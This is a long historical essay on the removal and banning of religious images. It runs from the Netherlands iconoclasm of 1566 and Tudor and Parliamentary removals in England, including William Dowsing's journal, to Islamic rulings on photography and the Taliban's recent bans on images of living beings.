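The Zurich method worked well in churches, because the craftsmen had time to be thorough and the council controlled the buildings. It had much less control over the images that donors had taken home. Zwingli's rule forbade honouring these too, but enforcing it would have meant watching people pray at home.

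### The Netherlands in 1566

Margaret of Parma governed the Netherlands for her Catholic half-brother, Philip II of Spain. In the spring of 1566 a group of nobles petitioned her to suspend the laws against heresy, and Calvinist preachers began to draw huge crowds to fields outside the cities. *Beeldenstorm* (Van Bruaene, Jonckheere and Suykerbuyk, 2016) describes the attacks on images that followed. On 10 August Sebastiaan Matte preached at Steenvoorde, in western Flanders, and his followers smashed the images in a nearby convent. Small bands attacked churches across the district over the following week. The attacks reached Antwerp on 20 August and cities such as Ghent and Tournai within days, then spread to Holland.

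Even here, some removals were orderly. When the magistrates of The Hague heard about Antwerp, they hired workers to take the images down quietly before a crowd could do it. At Diksmuide, outsiders cleared the church while the bailiff watched and made sure they spared its most expensive furnishings. In September and October, several northern authorities organised their own removals.

Nobody knows exactly how many churches lost their images. The Wanderer (2020), a Catholic newspaper, reports more than 400 churches and chapels across the Low Countries in less than two months. Other accounts give about 400 for Flanders alone, which would make the total much higher.

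The destruction was less complete than many people at the time believed. Suykerbuyk (2016), in *De sacra militia contra iconomachos*, finds that three of the ten largest cities, Brussels, Bruges and Lille, escaped it. Cities that escaped usually closed most of their gates, posted guards and put armed men in the churches.

In July 1567 Margaret's government wrote to 29 "good" towns and 26 "bad" ones, but the lists are a poor guide to where the damage occurred. Nijmegen had seen only isolated incidents but was listed as bad, probably because it had made a tolerant agreement with its Protestants. Kortrijk and Dordrecht were listed as good, although the courts later convicted a man in each town for breaking images.

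The number of artworks the crowds destroyed is even harder to estimate. Image-breaking resumed in the 1570s and early 1580s, when Calvinists governed several cities, and those removals had much longer-lasting effects. After Spain retook Antwerp in 1585, Catholics in the south began to refurnish their churches in the baroque style and removed many of the medieval furnishings that had survived. So if a Flemish church has lost its medieval altarpiece, Catholics may have removed it.

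Philip sent an army under the Duke of Alba, who set up a special court, the Council of Troubles, in 1567. Pollmann (2016), in *Iconoclasts Anonymous*, writes that the court convicted more than 10,000 people, that about a thousand people were executed, and that tens of thousands went into exile. These figures do not show how many people broke images, because the court also prosecuted people for standing by and letting it happen.

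In one story, an old woman from Souburg, in Zeeland, found a statue of Mary lying on the ground after the attacks and hit it with her slipper. According to a carpenter who wrote down his memories in 1602, the authorities hanged her, and hanged her husband for failing to restrain her.

Protestants were soon embarrassed by the attacks, and some claimed that priests or the Spanish Inquisition had hired the image-breakers to discredit them. UMass Dartmouth's *Iconoclasm Riots in the Low Countries 1566* (2016) includes an account by the Protestant historian Gerard Brandt, who blamed "the vilest of the Mob", along with thieves and prostitutes. These explanations were convenient for Protestants but do not fit the evidence well, because Calvinist preachers incited many of the attacks and some church councils paid the people who carried them out.

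Historians still disagree about why so many others joined in. Erich Kuttner, a German Marxist, saw a revolt of the hungry poor. The economic historian Herman Van der Wee pointed to middling families who feared losing what they had. Both explanations may help account for the timing, but neither explains why people short of food or money attacked statues. Religion has to be a large part of the reason they did.

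The crowds of 1566 cleared churches much faster than Zurich's craftsmen had, but the removals lasted mainly in the north, where Protestants won control of the government. In the south, the authorities soon began to restore the churches.

### Trent and Veronese

Rome largely ignored the dispute over images until the attacks on churches in France in 1561–62. In December 1563 the Council of Trent, a long-running assembly of Catholic bishops, issued a decree that required churches to keep images of Christ, Mary and the saints, and people to honour them, for the reason the Council of Nicaea had given. The decree also forbade people to believe that an image had any power in it or to ask it for favours.

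The decree also made bishops responsible for eliminating superstition and removing pictures that were lascivious or might teach uneducated people something false. Nobody could put up an "unusual" image without the bishop's approval. The decree did not define "unusual", so painters could not always tell in advance what would cause trouble.

In July 1573, the Inquisition summoned Paolo Veronese, one of the most successful painters in Venice, over an enormous Last Supper he had painted for the dining hall of a Dominican friary. The inquisitors asked why the picture included a jester with a parrot, a servant with a nosebleed and German soldiers with halberds. They also asked whether he knew that people in Germany used pictures like this to mock the Church. Veronese said that painters took the same liberties as poets and madmen, and that he had needed to fill space.

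The judges gave him three months to correct the painting at his own expense. Veronese left the soldiers and the jester in and added an inscription referring to chapter 5 of Luke's Gospel, in which the tax collector Levi gives a banquet for Jesus. The painting has been called *The Feast in the House of Levi* ever since.

The new title looks like a trick and may have been one, but the soldiers and the jester do suit Levi's house better than the Last Supper, because his guests in the Gospel are a disreputable crowd. If the judges mainly wanted a dignified Last Supper, the new title solved their problem, since the painting was no longer presented as one. But it left the jester and the German soldiers in a picture of Christ, so it failed if the judges wanted to keep such figures out.

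### What happened to the painters

Painters in some cities lost work well before anyone cleared the churches. Crowds wrecked Basel's churches in February 1529, but the city's painters' guild had already asked the town council for help in 1526 because its members had lost income and some had lost their businesses. Stewart (2015), in *The Artist's Lament in 1528*, attributes these losses to falling demand for religious and humanist images under the Reformation. Also in 1526, the scholar Erasmus wrote to a friend in Antwerp that the arts were "cold" in Basel and that the painter Hans Holbein was leaving for England to earn some money.

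Artists in Strasbourg also petitioned their council in the mid-1520s, saying that preaching had destroyed respect for images and that they had no other trade. Petitioners have reason to exaggerate their hardship, but artists who were not asking a council for anything complained too. In Nuremberg, Sebald Beham wrote in 1528 that people looked down on painting and that there was little demand for it.

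Beham's complaint also needs some caution. It appears in the introduction to his manual on drawing horses, which he offered as part of the remedy. He also left Nuremberg that year because the council had forbidden him to publish the manual until Albrecht Dürer's book on human proportions came out, which had little to do with demand.

Nuremberg became Lutheran in 1525 and kept its old altarpieces. Its painters lost commissions even though there was no general removal of images, probably because people who no longer believed an altarpiece would help their souls had much less reason to pay for one. Luther had predicted that images would lose their hold on people in this way.

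Some artists found other work. Holbein painted portraits at the court of Henry VIII. Beham settled in Frankfurt in 1531 and illustrated books for a printer there. He designed about 1,500 woodcuts over his career.

The change was slower in the Dutch Republic. The economist John Michael Montias studied lists of household goods in seventeenth-century Delft and found that religious subjects made up a shrinking share of the paintings, while landscapes gained ground. Calvinism can be only part of the explanation, because Calvin allowed pictures of historical events at home, and by then Delft's churches had been without their old images for decades. Painters were also producing landscapes quickly and cheaply for people who had never bought a painting before. The lists may make the change look later than it was, because they include pictures that a grandparent had bought and the family still had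 on its walls.

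## Image removal by law in England, 1538 to 1644

Zurich went from its first attacks on images to a general removal in nine months. England took about ten years, from 1538 to 1548, and began with a much narrower rule. Henry VIII had broken with the pope and made himself head of the English church, but he was cautious about images. According to *Foxe's Book of Martyrs*, a Protestant history of the church, the king's articles of religion of 1536 let images stay in churches as reminders of virtue, but bishops had to teach people not to kneel to them, burn incense to them or leave them offerings.

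### Abused images

In the autumn of 1538 Thomas Cromwell, the king's deputy in church affairs, issued orders, called injunctions, to the parish clergy. They had to take down at once any image they knew people had "abused" with pilgrimages or offerings. Nobody could put candles in front of any image from then on. Cromwell let other images stay, as "books of unlearned men", but he warned that the king meant to do more.

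Under this rule, whether an image had to be removed depended on how people had used it. Of two identical statues of Mary, one might have to be removed because pilgrims had visited it, while the other could stay.

The rule also relied on the parish priest to judge whether people had abused a statue. Cromwell complained that the clergy had tolerated pilgrimages because they profited from them, and he made any priest who had praised images recant in front of his parishioners. The priest judging the abuse might therefore have encouraged it himself or lived partly on the offerings.

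The famous shrines were easy cases. Foxe lists the images of Walsingham, Ipswich and Worcester among those destroyed in 1538, and adds that some images had machinery to make their eyes open and roll. He wanted to expose Catholic fraud, but he does not say which images had the machinery. He also credits the injunctions with the whole campaign, which cannot be quite right, because the authorities had burned a Welsh image called Darvell Gatheren at Smithfield, in London, in May, months before Cromwell issued the injunctions.

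### From some images to all of them

Henry died in January 1547 and left the throne to his nine-year-old son, Edward VI. The boy's uncle, the Duke of Somerset, governed for him and favoured the Protestants. That summer, the government's *Injunctions given by the most excellent Prince, Edward the VI* kept Cromwell's test and added incense to the list of abuses. Even a lawful image had to be removed if one person later burned incense to it. Only the clergy could take images down, "and none other private persons".

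Another clause went much further, requiring the clergy to destroy all pictures, paintings and other "monuments" of false miracles, pilgrimage, idolatry and superstition, until no memory of them remained on walls or in windows. The clergy also had to urge their parishioners to do the same at home. Yet the same injunctions described images as a reminder of the holy lives of the saints, so parishioners could quote them either to defend a window of St Catherine or to justify smashing it.

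The test of abuse was also hard to apply to an ordinary statue. Suppose a village church had a wooden statue of St Anne, and a few families had kept a candle burning in front of it until 1538, but no pilgrims had ever come. If only pilgrimage counted as abuse, the statue could stay. But Cromwell had named candles among the superstitious offerings, and if a candle was enough, almost no saint's statue in England was safe. Villagers might also disagree about whether there had been a candle.

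The government sent commissioners, known as visitors, around the country to check that parishes were obeying. Tudor Times' *Edward Seymour*, a life of Somerset, describes a wave of iconoclasm that followed, in which people smashed statues and stained glass and burned relics. The king's council worried about the disorder and tried to persuade people to cover images instead of destroying them.

In February 1548 the Privy Council stopped distinguishing between abused images and other images. It told Thomas Cranmer, the archbishop of Canterbury, that people were quarrelling almost everywhere over which images had been abused, and that the only quiet places were those that had already removed all their images. The encyclopedia article *Edwardian Reformation* dates the order to remove all images from churches to 21 February.

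The new rule was much easier to enforce, because a visitor only had to see that a statue was there and no longer needed to know its history. The council's explanation is plausible, since the old test was likely to cause arguments. But Somerset and Cranmer probably wanted the images gone anyway, and the quarrels gave them a respectable reason.

Parliament put the policy into a statute two years later. According to Wikipedia's *Putting away of Books and Images Act 1549*, the Act ordered everyone to deface and destroy images made for religious worship, and it penalised anyone who got in the way. It became law early in 1550, in a session that had begun in 1549. It also covered images already taken out of churches, so people could not legally save an image by removing it.

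### Tombs and the queen's cross

The Act exempted images on tombs unless people had commonly thought of the dead person as a saint. English churches had many of these images, including stone figures of knights, ladies and bishops.

If a mason had carved two identical bishops, the one on the tomb of a bishop nobody prayed to could stay, but the one in a niche labelled St Nicholas had to go. The exemption depended on the dead person's reputation, because the carving alone could not show whether it applied. Since the test was whether the person was "commonly" thought a saint, even a king's monument was not automatically safe. The pope had never canonized Henry VI, but large numbers of pilgrims had gone to his tomb at Windsor.

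The exemption suited the lawmakers, whose parents and grandparents were buried under many of these monuments. It is also reasonable, because a family that put up a statue of a dead father usually wanted people to remember him and pray for his soul, not to ask him for a miracle.

Some people ignored it. In September 1560 Elizabeth I, who had restored Protestant worship after the reign of her Catholic half-sister Mary, issued a proclamation against breaking monuments that had been set up for memory and not for superstition. One of her concerns was that tombs and brasses recorded family descent, which families could need to prove an inheritance.

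Elizabeth was less strict about images than most of her bishops. Her officials burned the carved crucifixes from London churches in 1559, but she kept a silver cross and candles in her own chapel. Some of her bishops were appalled. John Jewel, the new bishop of Salisbury, wrote to a friend in Zurich in February 1560 that he would give up his post if crosses returned to the churches. The crosses did not return, and Jewel remained bishop. The queen continued to keep a cross in her chapel, though she had to replace it after it was attacked in the 1560s.

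Jewel objected partly because the cross in the queen's chapel set an example. If the head of the church could have one without committing idolatry, it was harder to explain why a village could not.

### Whitewash and hiding places

Parish churchwardens, the laymen who looked after a church's building and money, carried out most of the removals. Their accounts record payments for pulling down statues, carting away rubble and buying lime to whiten the walls. Borough officials kept similar records. In 1563–4 the corporation of Stratford-upon-Avon paid two shillings for "defacing" images in its chapel. John Shakespeare, the playwright's father, was one of the officials responsible.

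A payment like this is good evidence that someone did some work, but little evidence of how thorough it was. At Stratford the workmen covered at least some of the paintings with limewash, which is cheap, quick to apply and protects what is underneath. People found them again in 1804.

Statues were harder to cover, so some parishioners hid them. In 1779 workmen at Flawford, in Nottinghamshire, found three alabaster figures under the floor of the chancel, the part of a church around the altar. Whoever buried them probably expected to dig them up again. Others had the chance to recover their statues when Mary I brought back Catholic worship in 1553 and told parishes to replace what they had lost.

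The best-known example is Morebath, a small and fairly poor parish on the edge of Exmoor, in Devon. The historian Eamon Duffy reconstructed its history in *The Voices of Morebath* (2001) from the accounts of Christopher Trychay, its priest from 1520 until his death in 1574. Early in his tenure, Trychay gave the church a statue of St Sidwell, a local saint, and his parishioners gave the statue gifts, including a silver shoe. Under Cromwell's rule on images, these gifts made the statue harder to justify keeping than one the parish had ignored.

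Morebath generally obeyed its orders. It stopped burning lights in front of its saints under Henry and stripped the church under Edward. But when Mary came to the throne, parishioners brought back images and other furnishings they had kept at home, and Trychay praised them for it in the accounts. Until then, anyone reading the accounts would have thought the parish had lost these things for good.

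Morebath is only one parish, whose priest left unusually detailed records, and people in more Protestant places may have been glad to see the images go. Still, it is a reason not to treat a church stripped of images as proof that people had changed their minds. Trychay conformed again under Elizabeth and stayed in his post.

### Parliament's ordinances

Painted windows largely survived the Tudor removals. William Harrison, an Essex clergyman, explained in 1577 that plain glass was scarce and expensive, so parishes were leaving the old windows to decay and replacing them little by little. Many were still there sixty years later.

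By then the argument had shifted to new furnishings. In the 1630s William Laud, the archbishop of Canterbury, had communion tables moved to the east end of churches, where altars had once stood, and railed off. The puritans, who wanted a more thoroughly Protestant church, thought he was leading England back to Catholicism. In September 1641 the House of Commons issued an order against "innovations" in worship that had "lately" come in without legal authority (reprinted in Spraggon 2012, *Parliamentary Legislation against Monuments of Superstition and Idolatry*).

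Civil war between Charles I and Parliament broke out in 1642. The next year, Parliament moved from recent changes to old images. The ordinance of 26 August 1643, reproduced in British History Online's *An Ordinance for the utter demolishing, removing and taking away of all* (1911), required parishes to remove or deface every crucifix, cross and picture of the Trinity, Mary or a saint, as well as "superstitious inscriptions", by 1 November. It also abolished stone altars and altar rails. Its rule on chancel floors kept part of the older complaint about novelty, since parishes only had to lower floors raised in the past twenty years.

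The ordinance required churchwardens to do the work and repair the damage at the parish's expense. If they failed to, they owed forty shillings to the local poor for every twenty days of delay, and from December a justice of the peace could have the work done and charge the parish for it.

Parliament widened the ban again on 9 May 1644 with *An Ordinance for the further demolishing of Monuments of Idolatry and Superstition* (British History Online, 1911). The ordinance added angels to the saints already banned, along with holy figures on communion plate, and removed the twenty-year limit on chancel floors. It also covered priests' vestments, holy-water fonts and organs. Organs do not depict anything, so by this point Parliament was banning a style of worship, of which images were only a part.

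Both ordinances kept the exemption for tombs, in nearly the same words as the Act of 1550. They protected the monument of any dead person not "commonly reputed or taken for a Saint".

### William Dowsing's journal

In most of England, it is hard to find out how far parishes obeyed these ordinances. Cambridgeshire and Suffolk are exceptions because William Dowsing, who enforced the ordinances there, kept a journal. Dowsing was a Suffolk farmer in his late forties with a large collection of religious books. *Breaking superstitious pictures* (The Diary Junction, 2016) recounts that the Earl of Manchester, who commanded Parliament's army in eastern England, first employed him to deal with supplies and prisoners. In December 1643, after the deadline had passed, Manchester commissioned him to enforce the ordinance.

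William Dowsing visited about a hundred parish churches in Cambridgeshire, about 150 in Suffolk, and the chapels of the Cambridge colleges, according to Blatchly, Cooper and colleagues in *The Journal of William Dowsing*. He used deputies for some of the work in Suffolk. According to Bansfield Benefice, a group of Suffolk parishes, he charged each church a noble (6s. 8d., or a third of a pound). If all 250 parish churches had paid in full, he would have collected about £83. The fee was a sixth of the fine for twenty days' delay, but the parish also had to pay for the work and the repairs.

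His entries are brief and mostly numbers. Those for 26 January 1644 cover seven churches, where he counted 43 broken pictures and 21 brass inscriptions taken up. He also ordered parishes to remove crosses and lower chancels. Nobody could do all of that thoroughly in one short winter day, so he must often have broken what he could reach and left instructions for the rest.

Dowsing seems to have been sincere. *'Down with it, even to the ground'*, a thesis on his beliefs, examines the notes he made in six volumes of sermons preached to Parliament. The preachers warned that God would punish England for idolatry, a warning that would have sounded urgent during a war.

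It is less certain whether Dowsing was also careful about the law. K. W. Musgrave, in the journal of the Framlingham and District Local History and Preservation Society (2002), argues that Dowsing stayed calm while his men got carried away, and made sure that they did nothing beyond the letter of his commission. But on 24 January 1644 he ordered the removal of twenty cherubim at Aldeburgh, and two days later he broke pictures of angels at Wickham. The ordinance in force at the time mentions only the Trinity, Mary and the saints, and Parliament did not add angels until May. Perhaps he considered angels superstitious in a general sense, or Manchester had given him wider powers.

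He had better legal grounds for taking brass inscriptions from tombs. Parliament's exemption for monuments protected the "Image, Picture, or Coat of Arms" of the dead, but Parliament had separately banned superstitious inscriptions, so an inscription could be removed while the figure above it stayed. At Snape he took up four brasses with words such as *ora pro nobis* ("pray for us").

Some parishes helped William Dowsing, but Bansfield Benefice says that he often met resistance or a refusal to cooperate and could call on soldiers if necessary. At Ufford, in Suffolk, he left orders in January 1644 and found at the end of August that the churchwardens had not carried them out. They had refused to give one of his men the key, and kept the party out of the church for more than two hours.

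Dowsing gave up his commission after Manchester fell from power in late 1644, and went back to farming.

### How far to trust it

Dowsing's original manuscripts are lost. The *Journal of William Dowsing* at the Society of Antiquaries of London is a copy of the Suffolk part. Edward Duck, an Ipswich brazier, made it in the 1750s. According to a note in the copy, the text comes from a manuscript in Dowsing's hand, from the library of his son Samuel, which a London bookseller bought in 1704. Duck's copy has 150 numbered entries, according to Archives Hub. The Cambridgeshire part was passed down separately, in a manuscript whose heading calls the work a "profanation". *East Anglian, or Notes and Queries* pointed out in the 1890s that this must be a copyist's word, since Dowsing would have called it a reformation.

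A copyist could easily have got some numbers wrong, and Dowsing's own counts are sometimes doubtful. At Clare, in Suffolk, he recorded a thousand superstitious pictures, which sounds like an estimate. It is also unclear what he counted as one picture. He could have entered a window with a dozen small saints as one picture or as twelve.

The journal is more reliable on where he went and what he objected to. He had no obvious reason to invent a visit to a village church, and entries recording just one or two brass inscriptions do not look like boasting. The entries are also good evidence that the Tudor removals were incomplete, since more than a century after Cromwell's injunctions he could still find dozens of images in a day, probably mostly in the windows that Harrison had described.

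An order in Dowsing's journal does not prove that anyone carried it out. At Aldeburgh he left all the cherubim and 38 pictures for a local preacher and a captain to deal with. He ordered twenty cherubim taken down at Blythburgh, where the roof still has carved angels. At King's College, Cambridge, he noted "1 thousand superstitious pictures", but the chapel has kept nearly all of its great sixteenth-century windows. Nobody knows why, though the cost of reglazing such a large building in winter may have been one reason.

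The journal also doesn't show who damaged a particular statue unless Dowsing described it. A headless saint in a Suffolk porch might have lost its head in 1548, in 1644, or to a boy with a stone in 1800. The journal can't show whether East Anglia suffered more damage than other regions, because nobody is known to have kept a comparable record elsewhere, and Dowsing may be notorious partly because he kept one.

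William Dowsing left some things he disapproved of intact. After the churchwardens at Ufford finally let him in, he described the tall gilded cover over the font, which is still there, as "glorious" and compared it to the pope's triple crown.

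## Photographs, television and mannequins under image bans, 1839 to 2026

In 1839 the French government published Louis Daguerre's method of fixing a camera's image on a silvered metal plate. Until then, people who made rules about images had assumed that someone carved, painted or wove each one. A photograph can be a closer likeness than any painting, but nobody draws it, so it was unclear whether a ban on making images covered photographs.

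### Whether a camera makes an image

The question was especially awkward for Muslim jurists, because the hadith on pictures condemn the maker for imitating God's creation. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i became grand mufti of Egypt in 1914. (A mufti is a scholar who gives legal opinions, called fatwas.) He wrote a treatise permitting photography, on the grounds that a camera only captures a reflection. He reasoned that nobody thinks a man has made a picture when he stands in front of a mirror. In his view, the photographer uses chemicals to stop the reflection from disappearing but adds nothing to the shape of the man, whom God made.

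A mufti of Tarim, in Yemen, who died in the 1960s took the same view. SeekersGuidance's *What Is the Ruling on Photography in Islam?* quotes him as saying that forbidden image-making means creating a form "that did not previously exist". Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, also argues in *What is the ruling on TV photos and camera pictures* that a photograph is a "picture" only figuratively, so the hadith does not cover it. It compares photographs to artificial silk, which men may wear although the Prophet forbade them silk.

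According to Jordan's Iftaa' Department, which also issues fatwas, most scholars at first disagreed and put photographs under the same rule as drawings. Some of their reasoning suggested that a photograph deserved prohibition more than a drawing because it is clearer.

Abd al-Aziz ibn Baz, the most influential Saudi scholar of the late twentieth century, held that a photograph is an image, whatever the method used to make it. The official Saudi fatwa committee, which he headed for many years, ruled that anyone who photographs a person or an animal must repent (Fatwa-Online, *Taking photographs*).

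Another strict scholar, Nasir al-Din al-Albani, pointed out that the photographer still presses the button with his hand. In *The Islamic Ruling Concerning Photography*, a conversation on the Muslim forum TurnToIslam, he imagines a machine that makes finished statues at the push of a button. He suggests that anyone who allows photographs because a machine makes them would have to allow the statues too.

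Al-Muti'i could answer that the statue machine gives its material a new shape, while a camera only keeps a reflection that was already there. A plaster cast of a living man's face is harder for his argument to handle, because it takes the shape directly from the man, much as a camera does. His argument also deals only with making pictures, but people can venerate a photograph on a wall as easily as a painting.

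Ibn Baz allowed photographs that people needed, such as those on identity papers. The fatwa website IslamQA applies the same exception to digital cameras in *Ruling on taking pictures with digital cameras and video cameras* (2014), which permits still pictures for passports, driving licences and notices about criminals, but not as mementoes. These exceptions make the ban depend partly on a picture's purpose, unlike al-Nawawi's medieval version.

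Other jurists judge a photograph only by what it shows. In *Taking photos with a mobile phone*, Al-Sawy (2011) allows any phone picture whose content is lawful. This permits a picture of a friend at lunch but not one that shows parts of the body that people must cover.

### Pictures on a screen

Another possibility with digital cameras was that a picture on a screen is not an image in the legal sense. Taqi Usmani, a Pakistani jurist and former judge, had already argued this about television and video. He held that a forbidden picture has to be fixed on something, as paint is fixed on a wall, and that a picture on a screen is closer to a shadow or a reflection because it disappears when the light does.

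The argument applies well to phones. A phone stores a photograph as numbers, so nobody who took the phone apart would find a face in it. The screen shows a pattern that looks like a face only while the file is open. If the owner prints the photograph, the face is fixed on paper, and the old dispute about cameras applies again.

One objection to treating digital photographs as impermanent is that a phone can show the same face repeatedly, which makes the image permanent enough for most purposes. A print in a locked drawer is also out of sight most of the time. IslamQA treats digital stills like other photographs but deals with video separately.

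Meanwhile, ordinary life made a general ban harder to follow. Usmānī (2018), in *The Issue of Photography, Camera, Videos and Drawing*, responds to questions about filming religious lessons, about schools that require children to draw living things, and about jobs that require photographs of the human body. (This is Rafi Usmani, Taqi's brother.)

### Television in Riyadh

King Faisal started a state television service in Riyadh and Jeddah in 1965. Saudi Arabia already had two stations, one run by American airmen at Dhahran since 1955 and one run by the oil company Aramco since 1957, but they served a small area in the east. Religious conservatives objected to the pictures of living beings and to the influence the programmes might have. The government tried to reassure them with religious programmes and strict censorship.

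Prince Khalid bin Musaid, a nephew of the king, led a protest against the Riyadh station that year, and security forces shot him dead. Accounts differ over whether he was shot at the station or later at his home, and over who fired first.

On 25 March 1975 Khalid's younger brother, also called Faisal, shot and killed the king at a reception in Riyadh. The authorities first described him as deranged, then found him sane and beheaded him that June. Many writers say he was avenging Khalid. That is plausible, but others suggested different family grudges, and ten years had passed since Khalid's death. Little suggests that he shared his brother's views on television. He had studied for years in the United States, where police arrested him over LSD.

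The protest did not stop the broadcasts. The fatwa committee that told photographers to repent was created in 1971, so the government was already showing pictures of people on television when the committee issued its ruling.

### The Hutterites' driving licences

In Canada, the dispute was over being photographed. The Hutterites are a Christian group, founded in the sixteenth century, who live in farming colonies and own property in common. Members of the Wilson Colony in Alberta, unlike some other Hutterites, believe that the commandment against likenesses forbids them to let anyone photograph them.

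Alberta began putting photographs on driving licences in 1974, but issued licences without them to people with religious objections. By 2003 there were 453 of these licences, and Hutterites held more than half. That year the province ended the exemption because it wanted every licence holder's photograph in a database, so that software could catch anyone who applied under two names.

The province offered to leave the photograph off the card and keep it only in the database, but the colony's members objected to having the picture taken at all. They proposed a licence without a photograph, marked as not valid for identification.

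Two Alberta courts ruled for the colony. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against it, four to three. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the majority, accepted that the rule limited members' religious freedom. She thought the limit was justified because any exemption would weaken the database, and because the colony could hire drivers.

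Justice Rosalie Abella, who dissented, pointed out that more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and so were not in the database. She thought that leaving out a few hundred more people would make little difference to identity fraud, while a colony whose members could not drive would lose much of its independence.

The 700,000 people with no licence are less relevant than they seem, because the province was trying to stop people from obtaining two licences. Abella's better point was that Alberta had allowed the exemption for 29 years and had no evidence that it caused harm.

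The decision left the 2003 rule in force and did not restore the exemption, so members of the colony had to choose between being photographed and giving up driving. Ibn Baz would have allowed the photograph because he counted identity papers as a need.

### The Bamiyan Buddhas

The Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001, banned television and photographs of living beings. They allowed photographs for identity documents, which kept some photographers' studios open. In Kandahar studios after the Taliban fell, the photographer Thomas Dworzak found portraits of Taliban fighters posing in front of painted scenery, some holding flowers.

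Two statues of the Buddha, about 55 and 38 metres high, had stood in a cliff at Bamiyan since roughly the sixth century. In 1999 the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, ordered officials to protect them. He reasoned that Afghanistan no longer had any Buddhists to worship them, and that they might bring in money from tourists. Rabban Gamliel had used a similar argument to excuse the statue of Aphrodite.

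In February 2001 Omar ordered the destruction of all statues in the country, saying that unbelievers had worshipped them and might do so again. The Taliban destroyed them over several weeks, using artillery and then explosives. Omar also ordered the slaughter of a hundred cows to atone for the delay. Muslim scholars from other countries, including Egypt's grand mufti, had gone to Kandahar to plead for the statues, without success.

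The Taliban's situation had changed since 1999, although the Buddhas and the number of Afghan Buddhists had not. The United Nations had tightened sanctions on the Taliban in December 2000, and a Taliban envoy said the leadership was angry at foreigners who offered money for statues while Afghan children were starving. Omar presented himself as someone who would break idols rather than sell them.

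Flood, whose article on Islamic iconoclasm starts from Bamiyan, thinks the Taliban were attacking the reverence that museums and foreign governments show for art. The timing supports him, and so does the Taliban's decision to fly in foreign journalists to see the empty niches. But Omar gave a religious reason, and his men also smashed many small figures in the Kabul museum that few foreigners had heard of. Omar may well have believed that reason and chosen the timing for political reasons.

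Since returning to power in August 2021, the Taliban have charged visitors to see the niches.

### Mannequins with bags on their heads

Around the beginning of 2022, officials of the Taliban's morality ministry in Herat told shopkeepers to get rid of their mannequins, calling them idols. The shopkeepers complained about the expense, and the officials agreed that cutting off the heads would be enough. A video of men sawing the heads off female mannequins spread widely online.

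Beheading mannequins had a good precedent in Gabriel's instruction to the Prophet. But mannequins are expensive, and a dress looks worse on a headless one. The ministry in Kabul also wanted the heads removed at first, but then let shopkeepers cover them instead. By January 2023, mannequins there in evening gowns had cloth sacks, foil or black plastic bags over their heads. Some shopkeepers made hoods to match the dresses.

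Covering a mannequin's head is a much weaker remedy than sawing it off. It would not pass Ibn Qudama's test, because the head is still there, and the shopkeeper can take the bag off when the inspector leaves. But an inspector can check a shop window from the street, which he could not do with the dolls in people's homes, and shopkeepers seem to have complied. Some of the Jewish rulings on dolls required even less.

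### The morality law of 2024

The Taliban did not ban television when they returned to power, and many of their fighters took selfies. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists, their supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, signed a morality law on 31 July 2024. The justice ministry published it on 21 August.

A translation is in Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Law on the Promotion of Virtue and Prevention of Vice* (2024). Three of its articles deal with pictures of "any animate object", meaning people and animals:

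- Article 17 requires news organisations to publish reports without them.
- Article 18 stops traders from selling them or using them in advertisements.
- Article 22 forbids anyone to make them on a phone or computer.

None of the three has an exception for identity papers, although the government issues passports with photographs. The morality ministry's enforcers can warn an offender, fine him, detain him for up to three days, or impose any other punishment they think appropriate that is not reserved for a court.

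Article 12 requires an offence to be evident without an investigation. If enforcers follow this, a man who photographs his children at home is fairly safe, but a cameraman at a public event is not.

The law's footnotes, which the Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025) also translated, justify the ban by citing passages from medieval commentaries on the hadith, including al-Nawawi's strict ruling. The note on phones and computers repeats these passages. It does not discuss whether a camera makes an image or whether a picture on a screen is fixed, the two questions jurists had argued about for a century.

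The quoted passages are also more lenient than the law in places, since they include al-Nawawi's exceptions for rugs, cushions and dolls.

### Province by province

The ministry did not enforce Article 17 everywhere at once. In October 2024 its spokesman said the law covered the whole country but officials would introduce it gradually and by persuasion. Dawn quoted him as saying, "Coercion has no place in the implementation of the law." AP's *Taliban-run media stops showing images of living beings in some Afghan provinces* (2024) reports that he named Takhar, Maidan Wardak and Kandahar as provinces where state media had received the instruction.

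The monitoring group Afghan Witness tracked the effects of the Taliban's ban on images of living beings. In Takhar, a private channel called Mah-e-Naw broadcast its logo with sound, and its news programme consisted of a presenter's voice over text and landscapes. In Badghis, officials announced the ban in a WhatsApp group for journalists, and the state broadcaster's branch and the only private channel both closed. According to Afghan Witness's *Taliban implements ban on living beings in media*, private channels in Kandahar reportedly had two months to switch to sound only.

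The ban kept spreading, although the counts do not always match:

| Date | Provinces with the ban, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | at least 5 |
| May 2025 | at least 16, or 18 |
| September 2025 | 22 |
| January 2026 | 24, then probably 25 |
| August 2026 | 25 |

The lower figure for May 2025 comes from a later report by Afghan Witness (2025). The higher one comes from a headline the Afghanistan Journalists Center (AFJC) published when the ban reached Panjshir. The figure for September 2025, when Herat came under the ban, is in a note to *Journalists and media workers*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). In January 2026, AFJC (2026) reported a ban in Uruzgan and said 23 other provinces already had one. Kapisa came under a ban the same month. Kabul Now's *Watchdog Records Over 100 Media Freedom Violations in Afghanistan in One Year* (2026) gives the August count, which is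 also AFJC's.

These figures count provinces where officials have announced a ban, but pictures of people still appeared in some of them. In Wardak, the state broadcaster's local branch was still posting people's faces two weeks after the ban began. The Kandahar branch blurred faces or left people out of its own posts, but shared other branches' posts that showed faces. The figures may also miss some restrictions. Nader (2026) writes in *Beyond the ‘Bibi’ controversy* that Taliban officials often give orders verbally, which leaves journalists without a document to prove them.

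Taliban leaders disagree about the ban. Afghan Witness cites a report that the defence minister, the interior minister and three deputy prime ministers opposed it as harmful to the movement. Supporters of the interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, circulated a film from the 1990s in which his late father approves of pictures in some cases, especially if they help jihad. Other officials complied, and two ministries took their ministers' photographs off their websites, though one remained on a biography page.

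Some senior officials have continued to appear on camera. In October 2025 the foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, held press conferences in New Delhi in front of television cameras. No published exemption covers him. A government that wants foreign recognition can hardly keep its foreign minister out of photographs. It can excuse his appearances on the grounds that the law is being introduced gradually.

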